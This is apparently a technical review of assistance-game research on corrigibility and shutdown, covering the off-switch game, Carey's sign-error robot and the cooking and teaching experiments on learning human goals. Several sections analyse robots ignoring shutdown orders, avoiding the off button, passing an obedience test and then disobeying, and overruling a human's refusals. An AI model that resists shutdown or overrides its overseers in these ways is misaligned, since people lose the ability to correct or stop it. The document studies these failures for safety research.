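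But the test can miss a small gap in the robot's features. With ten actions and nine or more randomly drawn features, every action is best under some θ, so a robot that lacks just one of the ten features would pass every time. A robot with only one feature would soon fail, because at most two of the ten actions could ever be best.

Researchers have since developed other ways to detect such gaps. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods that flag human input the robot's model can't explain, or that look for features the human's teaching left underspecified. Its own method also uses the diagnosis to choose questions that ask the human to compare pairs of possible behaviours.

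### A sign error that her orders cannot correct

Carey took the same model and asked what happens if a programmer makes a mistake in the reward function. The robot can take a risky action, worth 2 − 52θ to the human, or a safe one, worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code contains a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
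|---|---|---|
| True value of the risky action | 2 | −50 |
| Value according to the faulty robot | 2 | 54 |
| Value of the safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the value of θ, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ = 1, and the resulting payoff of −50 lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the expected payoff is at most −1.05.

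Carey then let the human order a shutdown after the robot chose the risky action but before the harm occurred. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates an expected gain of 54 from continuing and ignores her. No strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff.

Carey's robot correctly assumes that the human nearly always orders the best action and errs less than 1% of the time, but its model of rewards is wrong. This affects the guarantee because the robot needs both its model of the human and its model of rewards to interpret an order. Since it thinks the risky action is always best, it takes her order to play safe as one of her rare errors. Allowing for human error is realistic, but it also lets a faulty robot explain away her objections. If the robot thought she was infallible, it couldn't dismiss the order as a mistake, and the order would at least show that something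 was wrong with its model.

The theorem that the optimal robot never does worse than an obedient one assumes the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, so, as Carey points out, it doesn't apply here. Giving the robot more orders won't help either, because no value of θ can represent the missing minus sign.

If designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can do well by ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, so her expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

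This works only if the robot can't avoid the situation in which she can press the button. Carey added a route around it, and the faulty robot took that route because she might otherwise shut it down by what it considers a mistake. The expected loss of 2.5 came back. He tried two repairs:

- Paying the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot stop, but the working robot stops too, so the human gets nothing.
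- Paying it exactly what it would have expected to earn by continuing, an approach called utility indifference, works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little. If avoiding it brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts from the button, the robot avoids it.

Carey also found a way to defeat the ten-order test. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same, and always performs the bad one when the robot acts for itself. The human orders the good action every time. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the test, and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the robot has permanently stopped obeying shutdown orders.

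### Whether programming errors are a fair objection

One reply to Carey is that any method can fail if someone builds it wrongly. Adam Gleave, a co-author of *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, made this point in the discussion below the post, adding that some methods are more fragile than others. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, the inventors of assistance games never believed they had solved corrigibility for robots with the kind of error Carey introduced.

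However, Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases in which all other assurances have failed, so it should not depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being free of critical errors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported his work, likewise concluded in its announcement, *New paper*, that a system that learns its utility function still needs additional lines of defence.

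The rejoinder is the stronger argument about the off switch. A wrong prior may be an ordinary engineering fault, but here it also disables the means of correcting it. Carey and Everitt later similarly noted that an inaccurate prior makes instructions less able to correct important errors.

Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override everything else. The robot should have no incentive to remove it and some small incentive to keep it. He thought such a system could be described as an assistance game but did not construct one.

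Carey and Everitt have since defined how such a robot would need to behave. It must shut down whenever the human asks, make sure that she asks whenever letting it continue would leave her worse off given what she knows, and never create a situation where shutting it down does harm on average. They prove that any robot meeting all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for her. The definition allows for human error only if she asks for shutdown too often, not if she fails to ask when it is needed. They also proposed an algorithm, but it requires the robot to represent concepts that are hard to specify, such as human vigilance.

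Another approach keeps shutdown inside the robot's utility function but gives it absolute priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rank outcomes first by whether the robot follows the shutdown instruction and only then by how well it does its task. No task reward can then outweigh disobedience. The 54 that gives Carey's faulty robot a reason to disobey would no longer matter, but an error in the top-priority rule still would. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of preference would be hard for a robot to learn from data.

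### What happens when the robot has nothing left to learn

Carey's robot is wrong from the start, while a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference, concerns a robot that is still uncertain but expects to settle on the wrong goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a robot that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch, so it rules out blue. It could now guess between the other two, or let itself be switched off and leave the choice to people who know the answer. In the off-switch game, it would do better to let itself be switched off.

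With more time, the robot can also refuse to shut down, find out which of the two things people prefer, and then produce it. By its own estimate, this is better than guessing or shutting down. People may be happy with the result if what they really want is on the robot's list of possibilities. Otherwise, its uncertainty has only delayed the bad outcome.

The article prompted an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell objected that it understated the progress made by having machines learn human values. He compared this to writing down a correct algorithm for square roots, which is a real advance over trying to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards a robot that needs no correction, but not towards one that accepts correction. He said that if the learning rule leads to the wrong goal, it makes no difference that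 the rule was supposed to be about humans. Russell also maintained that the robot would still let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the original off-switch paper.

Russell and Yudkowsky's disagreement depends largely on the robot's prior over the human's goals. If the prior includes her true goals and the robot's model of her is right, Milli and colleagues' theorems support Russell's optimism that the robot will learn what she wants and override only her mistakes. They support the claim that the robot will always let her switch it off only if she is also rational. If the prior leaves out her true goals, the theorems no longer apply and Yudkowsky's objection stands.

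### Longer plans and harder judgements

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* adds that people may become less reliable as robots take on longer tasks. In its version of the off-switch game, the robot can propose to a human a plan that covers many rounds, with steps that depend on her answers. Freedman and Gleave argue that such plans are much harder to judge than single actions. If her error rate grows with the length of the plan, an optimal robot becomes increasingly willing to disregard her shutdown commands. They support this by reasoning alone and did not test it with people.

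One suggestion is that the human approve only plans that consult her about each small action. But this takes a lot of her time, and an assistant that asks before picking up every mug would be nearly useless. A commenter also doubted that small actions are safe to judge, since a person approving individual bits sent over an internet connection would have no idea what they were for. Freedman shared this concern and added that actions have no natural size. "Make paperclips" could be one step in a larger plan or thousands of movements of a robot arm.

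The same commenter thought the post put too much weight on irrationality. In their view, a human's errors are mostly not a problem if the robot knows exactly how she errs and its prior covers her real values. This fits Milli and colleagues' results. Freedman replied that reducing errors in the human model to zero "seems categorically impossible", so she would rather look for robots that still behave well when the model is wrong.

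Some disobedience is also milder than Carey's examples suggest. In the 100-round game from the same post, the robot ignores the shutdown order but drops the action the human rejected and waits for the next round, whereas Carey's faulty robot goes ahead with the action the human is trying to stop. Freedman and Gleave propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and finding out how much near-corrigible behaviour is safe.

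### Misleading answers and the return of the prior

Neth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any programming error. In his second hotel example, asking Alice was only slightly better than booking at once (40.5 against 40). If her answer is misleading with probability ε, whichever answer is correct, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. The robot therefore books without asking if ε is above about 1.2%. A bad phone line could cause this many errors, and so could lying, self-deception or strategic behaviour, which are harder to fix.

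At ε = 2%, the robot would book the hotel even if it could hear her answer first. After a refusal, it would correctly infer that there is about an 84% chance she doesn't want the hotel. But it expects her to lose only 5 on average if she doesn't want it and to gain 45 if she does, so it would overrule her because booking still has an expected value of about 2.8.

If Alice's answers are unreliable and the robot has good reason to think she wants the hotel, it arguably should disobey her, because obeying would serve her badly. Neth accepts this for a robot with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly in advance. If the human's answers can be misleading, the robot's willingness to defer depends on its prior, and a good prior over human preferences is presumably about as hard to specify as a good reward function.

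Neth also doubts that real robots can be certain of updating their beliefs correctly, as the off-switch theorem requires. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated robot would know that it might update wrongly. Any chance of such an error creates situations in which a robot that maximizes expected utility will refuse free information.

None of this shows how often robots would refuse to defer when it matters most. Neth argues that the chance of refusal is substantial, because misleading answers are common, and that even one refusal could have irreversible effects. His example is a robot that is confident in a plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, permanently turning the sky orange. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more sceptical of arguments that shutdown is difficult. He points out that a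 robot could resist shutdown in some situations without resisting it when the alternative is an existential catastrophe, and that existing arguments need substantial extra assumptions to get from the first kind of resistance to the second.

The one-round accuracy rule lends Thorstad some support. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 500. The robot should then defer to anyone who is right more than about two-thirds of the time. In the earlier example, where the possible loss was only 20, the person had to be right more than 98% of the time. A robot that recognizes a potential disaster therefore has a strong reason to ask, but a robot with a prior like the one Neth worries about, or a sign error like Carey's, might not recognize it.

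### Verdict

Deference over time is **lost**. If the human makes mistakes, even an optimal robot with a correct model eventually disobeys some of her orders, which can include an order to shut down. A robot with an incorrect reward model can also ignore a correct shutdown order.

The benefit to the human is **kept under a new condition**, which is that the robot's prior includes her true goals and its model of the human is correct. Her payoff then approaches what an ideal human would get, and until it does, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the model is wrong, she can end up worse off than with the obedient robot.

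These models do not test whether the robot has an incentive to hide information, because the human knows what she wants and sees the same situation as the robot.

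## Solving the full game when the human is not optimal

In Milli and colleagues' model, the human gives orders but does not choose them to teach the robot. In a full assistance game, she can also teach by choosing actions partly for how the robot will respond. This makes a fallible human much harder to model, because her behaviour depends on the robot's plan, which depends on how the robot interprets her behaviour.

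### Why the first method needed a rational human

Games in which several players hold private information are among the hardest planning problems, because each player may need to track what the others believe about its own beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this difficulty for assistance games, where the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ. They imagined a coordinator that directs both players but sees only what both can see. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take. Because the coordinator doesn't know θ, it gives the human a decision rule listing an action for each possible value of θ. Finding the best instructions is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem with a single decision-maker who can't see the whole situation.

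The full game is hard to solve because there are so many possible decision rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), but she can't tell the robot which. On each turn, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or waits. The team earns a reward of 1 for making the right meal and 0 otherwise.

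With four actions and two recipes, there are 4² = 16 decision rules for the human. Pairing each rule with each of the robot's four actions gives the coordinator 64 options per turn. With six recipes, it would have 16,384. In general, the number of options is the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of possible goals, times the number of robot actions.

The coordinator also assumes that the human will follow her rule exactly, so the robot's half of the plan is optimal only if she always takes the optimal action. A planner could treat a human who follows a fixed noisy rule as part of the environment, but the model would then leave out her incentive to teach.

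### An earlier version for Boltzmann-rational humans

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, kept the teaching but let the human make mistakes. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, and the value of each action includes the later benefit of the robot understanding her better. The robot takes this into account when it updates its belief about θ. A solution is a fixed point in which the robot interprets her actions correctly given how she chooses them, and she chooses them given how the robot will interpret them.

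They tested this on a similar cooking task with four recipes. The table compares two human-robot pairs. In the first, the human teaches and the robot expects her to teach. In the second, the human is literal and the robot interprets her actions only as pursuit of her goal.

| Human's rationality | Success, literal pair | Success, teaching pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
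| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps at β = 1 because the human is close to choosing at random. Success is worth 1, so she is only about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action that guarantees success as one that guarantees failure, compared with about 148 times as likely at β = 5.

This approach covers only Boltzmann-rational humans. It also assumes that the human can work out what the robot currently believes, and it treats any errors in her estimate as part of her noise.

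### The modified Bellman update

Malik and colleagues extended the approach to other kinds of human and made it much faster. They noticed that a planning algorithm already has access to the robot's planned response to each human action. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can use these responses to calculate how good each action is for her and predict her choice, instead of searching through all her decision rules.

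A Bellman update calculates the value of an action from the value of what follows it. Here it applies to a conditional plan σ, which consists of a robot action a_R and a follow-up plan v(a_H) for each human action a_H. The algorithm stores the plan's value, α_σ(s), for every combination s of world state and human goal.

1. It starts at the end of the game and works backwards, so the values of all follow-up plans are already known.
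2. It builds candidate plans by pairing each robot action with a follow-up plan for every possible human action.
3. For each s, it calculates the value of each human action:
 Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′).
 The sum runs over possible next states s′, and T is the probability of reaching each one.
4. It converts these values into choice probabilities, π_H(a_H | Q_H), using the rule that is supposed to describe the human. For a Boltzmann-rational human, they are proportional to exp(βQ_H).
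5. It calculates the value of the plan:
 α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H, σ).
 The sum runs over her actions, R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor.
6. It discards plans that are not best under any belief about her goal, then moves back one step. At the start of the game, it chooses the plan with the highest average value under the robot's prior.

The algorithm now chooses among only the robot's own actions, so in the cooking task it has 4 options instead of 64. Malik and colleagues proved that this cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor equal to the number of decision rules. The human's rule in step 4 can take many forms, as long as it depends on her action values.

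### Why the human waits

In the solution Malik and colleagues describe, the robot starts by preparing meat. The human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich.

Waiting would waste a turn if the human were cooking alone. A literal human instead picks at random among the ingredients in her recipe, which are bread and meat for a sandwich, or bread, meat and tomatoes for soup. If she prepares bread, a robot that started with equal odds on the two recipes can be only 60% sure that she wants a sandwich, so it may add tomatoes and spoil it.

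Suppose each player has two turns and the robot plans to treat bread as a sign that the human wants soup. It will make tomatoes if she makes bread, and bread if she does anything else. If she wants a sandwich, her only good first move is to wait. The robot will then make one piece of bread and she can make the other. Waiting makes no sense if she wants soup, because soup would still need three ingredients and the players would have only two actions left.

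The same calculation works for a noisy human. On the last turn, exactly one of her four actions completes the sandwich, and with β = 5 she chooses it about 98% of the time. Waiting on the first turn is therefore worth about 0.98, ignoring discounting, and her other actions are worth nothing. She waits about 98% of the time, so the pair makes the sandwich about 96% of the time. With β = 1, they succeed about 17% of the time. Her errors compound because a higher chance of failing on the last turn makes waiting on the first turn less valuable, which in this model makes her less likely to wait.

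But the robot could just as well treat bread as a sign that she wants a sandwich and respond with more bread. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes such a solution. Either convention always works if the human is rational and knows which one the robot is using. If she makes bread to ask for a sandwich while the robot takes bread to mean soup, they fail. The algorithm settles on a convention, but a real person would have to learn or guess it. Hadfield-Menell therefore warns that an optimal pair of policies is not robust to coordination failures.

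Fisac and colleagues give a starker example, in which a human presses a blue or red button to request a blue or red object. Matching the colours is the natural convention, but swapping them works equally well if both players expect it. The researchers suggest that people tend to settle on the more obvious convention, and that robots will need to take this into account.

### How much faster it is

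Malik and colleagues first compared the old and new updates on a cooking task with two ingredients. With two recipes, the time needed to find the best robot policy fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.07. With three recipes, it fell from 395 seconds to 0.11, making the new method about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, but the new one solved every problem with up to six recipes in less than half a second. Adding ingredients was harder for both methods. With three ingredients, the old method failed to finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds.

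The update also improved approximate algorithms, which are less exact but can handle larger problems. One of them found no successful plan for a five-ingredient task within an hour, but with the update it reached the maximum value on tasks with up to seven ingredients. The largest problem that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

These were large games for 2018. *AssistanceZero* has since handled a far larger game about building in Minecraft. It trains its assistant as the best response to a fixed human model, so the simulated human does not replan when the assistant's policy changes. Lazarski and Fisac say that exact planning of the kind Malik and colleagues studied is still too slow for a robot to do during an interaction.

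### What happens when the robot misjudges the human

Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the human does not behave as the robot expects. Using three ingredients and four recipes, they simulated four kinds of human, each either teaching or literal and either rational or Boltzmann-rational. They trained a robot for each kind and paired every robot with all four kinds of human.

| Human | Average success with all four robots | Success with the robot trained for her |
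|---|---|---|
| Teaching, rational | 94% | 100% |
| Teaching, noisy | 91% | 97% |
| Literal, rational | 70% | 70% |
| Literal, noisy | 41% | 48% |

On average, noise lowered success by about 3 percentage points when the human was teaching and by 29 points when she was literal. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the team more robust to her mistakes.

The last column supports this, because there the robot has the right model of the human. Even a robot that knew exactly how a noisy literal human behaved failed more than half the time. But a noisy teaching human did almost as well with a robot that thought she was a rational teacher (96%) as with one that knew about her noise (97%). So her teaching mattered far more than whether the robot modelled her mistakes.

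Small differences in these results should not carry much weight. One robot with the wrong model of the rational literal human succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the robot trained for her. An exact best response can't really be worse than another policy, so the gap is probably sampling noise. (Whether it is worse to mistake a literal human for a teacher or the reverse is a separate dispute, which Lazarski and Fisac's 2026 work has taken up.)

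The model also makes a teaching human's noise unusually harmless. Her error rate depends on her action values, which already include the benefit of being understood, so she rarely slips when a misunderstanding would ruin the meal. A real person might slip then if she has misjudged what the robot has understood. Fisac and colleagues' results at β = 1 also show that teaching can't make up for the human's noise if there is enough of it.

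A larger follow-up test included more kinds of error, with ten noise patterns made from five levels of rationality, each with and without a bias towards waiting. The five levels were a perfectly rational human, Boltzmann-rational humans with β = 1 and β = 5, and humans who usually took the best action but chose at random 1% or 10% of the time. The biased humans received a bonus of 0.25 whenever they waited. This bias is useful to test because waiting can itself be a signal, so a person who likes to wait could confuse the robot. The paper's main text refers to 20 behaviours, presumably because each pattern had a teaching and a literal version. Teams again did much better when the human taught, and their performance suffered less from her errors.

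### A small trial with people

Simulated teachers are programmed to teach, so Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out whether people would teach too. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 25, and most had a technical background. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, one trained to expect teaching and one trained to expect a literal human. They completed four tasks with each robot. Each task had two to five possible recipes and gave the participant two turns.

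Across all the tasks, the robot that expected teaching was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It had a clear advantage with five recipes and none with fewer. Each participant did the five-recipe task only once with each robot, so that advantage is based on just 12 attempts per robot. Of the 12 participants, 10 preferred the robot that expected teaching and 9 found it easier to work with.

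The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching, so the study can't show that people teach without being prompted. Many participants reported behaving similarly with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This hints that teaching comes naturally, but the evidence is self-reported and the task was very short. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

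### How much rationality the method still assumes

Malik and colleagues present their update as a way to relax the assumption that the human is rational. The update allows her to choose the wrong action, but the robot has to know the rule that produces her mistakes, including the value of β if she is Boltzmann-rational. The resulting robot policy is optimal for a human who follows that rule.

The rest of her reasoning remains close to ideal. She knows her goal and sees the whole kitchen. The algorithm calculates her action values from the robot's actual plan, so she also knows how the robot will respond to anything she does and can't forget that it is learning from her. Her only possible mistake is to choose an action with a lower value than the best one available.

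Malik and colleagues proved that the update finds an optimal policy when the human is rational, but they gave no such proof for noisy humans, and the argument does not carry over. Planning a better response to one of a rational human's actions can never lower the team's payoff, but it can when the human is Boltzmann-rational. For example, if she has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and β = 5, her expected payoff is 0.993. If the robot raises the value of the bad action to 0.5 by planning a better response to it, her expected payoff falls to 0.962 because she chooses that action more often.

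A robot could therefore do better by planning to respond badly to her mistakes, as a deterrent. The usual pruning in step 6 would discard such a response because it looks worse under every belief about her goal, so the algorithm can miss the plan with the highest expected payoff. People might prefer that it miss this plan, since the robot would sometimes have to carry out the threat.

### Verdict

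The researchers did not test deference. None of the cooking tasks has an off switch, and they measured only how well the team made the right meal. In its update, the robot could treat a shutdown order as one more human action, but it might then dismiss the order as a mistake, as in Milli and colleagues' model.

The benefit to the human is **kept under a new condition**, though the evidence comes from small simulated tasks. Her payoff stays close to an ideal human's if she still teaches, doesn't make mistakes too often, and shares a convention with the robot for what her actions mean. If she is literal and noisy, her payoff is much lower even when the robot models her correctly.

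The robot's incentive to hide information is **not tested**, because both players see the same kitchen.

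## Whether the human is teaching or simply acting

The cooking experiments went best when the human taught and the robot expected her to. In ordinary life, nobody tells the robot whether a person is teaching or simply acting. Someone who lays the table in front of a household robot may be choosing each step to show it how she likes things done, or she may just be getting ready for dinner. The same movements mean different things in the two cases, so the robot has to assume which case it is in, and it may be wrong.

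Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does more harm, and concluded that it is safer for a robot to take people literally. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac replied that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it.

### Two kinds of human and two kinds of robot

In Milli and Dragan's illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and watches a human take one walk to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human has no preference and picks it half the time. A pedagogic human always picks the grass, to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

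If a person takes the pavement instead of the grass, a pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, concludes that the grass is off limits, because otherwise she would have walked on it. A literal robot concludes only that the grass is more likely to be off limits. The pragmatic robot infers too much if she wasn't teaching, while the literal robot infers too little if she was.

Suppose the grass is open 80% of the time and both robots start with that estimate. When the literal robot sees her on the pavement, it lowers its estimate to 67%, so it still guesses "open". The table shows how often each robot guesses correctly.

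| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% |

### Why one mistake is worse than the other

Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff. U(H, R) denotes the expected payoff of a human-robot pair. Subscript 0 marks the literal version of each player, and subscript 1 marks the pedagogic human and the pragmatic robot. The proof has three steps.

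1. The pragmatic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic human, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. The pedagogic human chooses her behaviour to improve on the literal human's when the robot is literal, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal human, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Chaining these together gives U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁). Taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating a literal human as a teacher. (Milli and Dragan write that the second mistake is always worse, but the inequalities allow ties.)

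The human doesn't have to be rational for this and can make any errors, as long as her teaching leaves the pair no worse off than if she had acted literally. But steps 1 and 3 require the robot to have an accurate model of the human it expects and an accurate prior over her goals.

The theorem compares two mistakes, but a designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to choose between whole columns of the table. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot gains 20 percentage points if the human is teaching and loses 20 if she isn't, so it is the better choice whenever she is more likely than not to be teaching. The literal robot has the better worst case, both here and in general, which is a good reason for a cautious designer to choose it. Other designers also need to know how often people teach.

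### What people do when someone asks them to teach

Milli and Dragan took their evidence about real people from an online experiment that Ho, Littman and colleagues described in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). The researchers excluded two of the 60 participants because of missing data. Each participant moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe.

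Half of them played only for their own points, worth two cents each. The others also learned that a partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn the partner's points as well as their own. These teachers took detours through several safe colours and often doubled back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Teaching didn't noticeably reduce their own scores, probably because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them points.

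Milli and Dragan gave the recorded paths to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, and measured how often each robot's best guess was the true reward function. The human models came from a follow-up paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, and used the settings that best matched participants' behavior. So the pragmatic robot had about as good a model of human teaching as was available at the time.

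As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference was not statistically significant. In theory, the pragmatic robot should do better with teachers, and it did when the teachers were simulated.

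Some of the people asked to teach may not really have been doing so. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who only played for points, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When they simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

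They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and simply acting from one step to the next. An even mixture of the two fitted the teaching group best overall. If everyone had behaved that way, the pragmatic robot would have been 97% accurate. But people varied a lot, and with a separate mixture for each person, the robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

This explains only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have outperformed the literal one, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown differences the best reason to prefer a literal robot.

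#### Why a better human model may not help

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of how people teach, the step-by-step mixture. The new model predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting behaviour and inferring goals from it are different tasks, and a model can get better at one while getting worse at the other.

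Their proof uses a small made-up dataset. People with goal A do x twice and y once, while people with goal B do y twice and z four times. A model that matches these frequencies exactly gives y a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so a robot that sees y learns nothing. Another model wrongly gives y a probability of 2/3 under goal B. It predicts behaviour less well, but it treats y as evidence for B, which is correct in two cases out of three. Its probability of the right goals in all three cases is 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the accurate model. (The paper prints an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the comparison.)

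The less accurate model does better here because the robot's prior is also wrong. The robot treats goals A and B as equally likely, but B is twice as common in the data, and this error partly cancels the model's error. With a correct prior, no model could do better on average than one that uses the exact frequencies. Real human models are never exact, though, so the warning still applies.

#### People as the audience

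People seem to do better than the pragmatic robot did. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), new participants watched the same recorded paths and judged which colours were safe. Telling some of them that the person on the grid was trying to communicate raised their odds of a correct judgement by about 14%. The researchers found no sign that this effect depended on whether the person really had been teaching, so a mistaken pragmatic reading didn't clearly make judgements worse.

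Watching a teacher instead of someone who was just playing had a larger effect, raising the odds by about 50%. In a second task, about how certain tiles worked, watching a teacher more than doubled the odds, while expecting a teacher made no difference. In these experiments, whether the demonstrator was teaching mattered much more than whether the audience knew it. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers should make robots easier to teach instead of relying on delicate assumptions about teachers.

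### A goal the literal robot cannot learn in time

Lazarski and Fisac describe a game in which the human can't communicate her goal to a literal robot at all. They are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the human knows which one she wants. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds the last one. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

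Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants it must put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either position is fine, so she picks the side half the time. By Bayes' rule, a literal robot that sees a side block gives the wide shape a probability of

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this comes to only 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have concluded that she wanted the tall shape and would have put the last block at the side. Either way, she gets the tall shape. The same happens whenever b is below 1/3.

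Making the human more rational can't help, because the formula already assumes that she never makes mistakes. The difficulty remains because her best move for the wide shape is also a good move for the tall one. More generally, suppose a literal robot starts with belief b in her true goal and sees an action that is one of k equally good options under that goal and one of m under a rival goal. If m is at least as large as k, the robot's belief in the true goal cannot rise above mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). In *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton thesis on the same problem, Lazarski (2026) calls this a hard bound on what the robot can infer.

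The grass example has the same structure. A side block corresponds to a walk on the pavement, and the wide shape corresponds to a ban on the grass. Milli and Dragan's literal robot always guessed "open", so it was right 80% of the time but wrong every time the grass was off limits.

### How the pragmatic robot gets past the limit

Lazarski and Fisac's pragmatic robot infers what the human's move means by modeling a series of simpler players. The figures below use b = 0.2 and assume that the modeled literal robot is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

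1. It starts with a solitary human who builds as though nobody else were there. She puts her block at the side for the wide shape and in either place for the tall one.
2. It then imagines a literal robot that learns from this human but sometimes slips. After a side block, this robot puts its own block on top 66% of the time and at the side 34% of the time. After a top block, it puts its own at the side 88% of the time.
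3. Next comes a pedagogic human who can predict those responses. If she wants the wide shape, a side block gives her a 34% chance of getting it and a top block gives her none. If she wants the tall shape, a top block gives her an 88% chance and a side block only 66%. Each goal now has a single best move.
4. The pragmatic robot reads her actual move as that human's. A side block means the wide shape and a top block means the tall one.

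The imagined robot has to be slightly unreliable for this to work. If it never made mistakes, it would build the tall shape whatever the human did, and she would have no reason to prefer one move over the other.

With a perfectly rational pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape from any prior that doesn't rule that shape out. It puts its own block at the side every time, so the human's block determines the shape. The literal robot, when it starts confident of the tall shape, waits to see where she puts her block and then cancels out her choice.

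#### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in what they call action-separable games, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. Each goal must also have its own best actions for the pedagogic human, with no action shared between goals. She therefore needs at least as many distinguishable actions as there are goals, so one action could never be enough in a game with as many goals as the one in *AssistanceZero*.

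Finally, she must not lose anything by signalling. This condition fails in the paperclip example, where she lost 0.02 by teaching. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm checks whether a game is action-separable before it returns a plan, which would at least reveal when the theorem doesn't apply. They leave to later work the games in which an action only narrows down the possible goals.

### How ideal the human has to be

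The pragmatic robot doesn't have to assume that the human is perfectly rational, but it must assume a high enough β. In the block game with b = 0.2 and the same imagined robot, it needs to assume a β of at least about 2.7 for a side block to make it think the wide shape is more likely. If it assumes β = 1, its belief in the wide shape only reaches 31%, so it builds the tall shape whatever the human does, just like the literal robot.

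The requirement becomes extreme when the prior is low. If b is 0.01, the robot has to assume a β of about 270. A pedagogic human who wants the tall shape then gains only 0.017 points by putting her block on top instead of at the side. The robot can treat a side block as a clear signal only if it assumes she will notice a difference that small and act on it almost every time.

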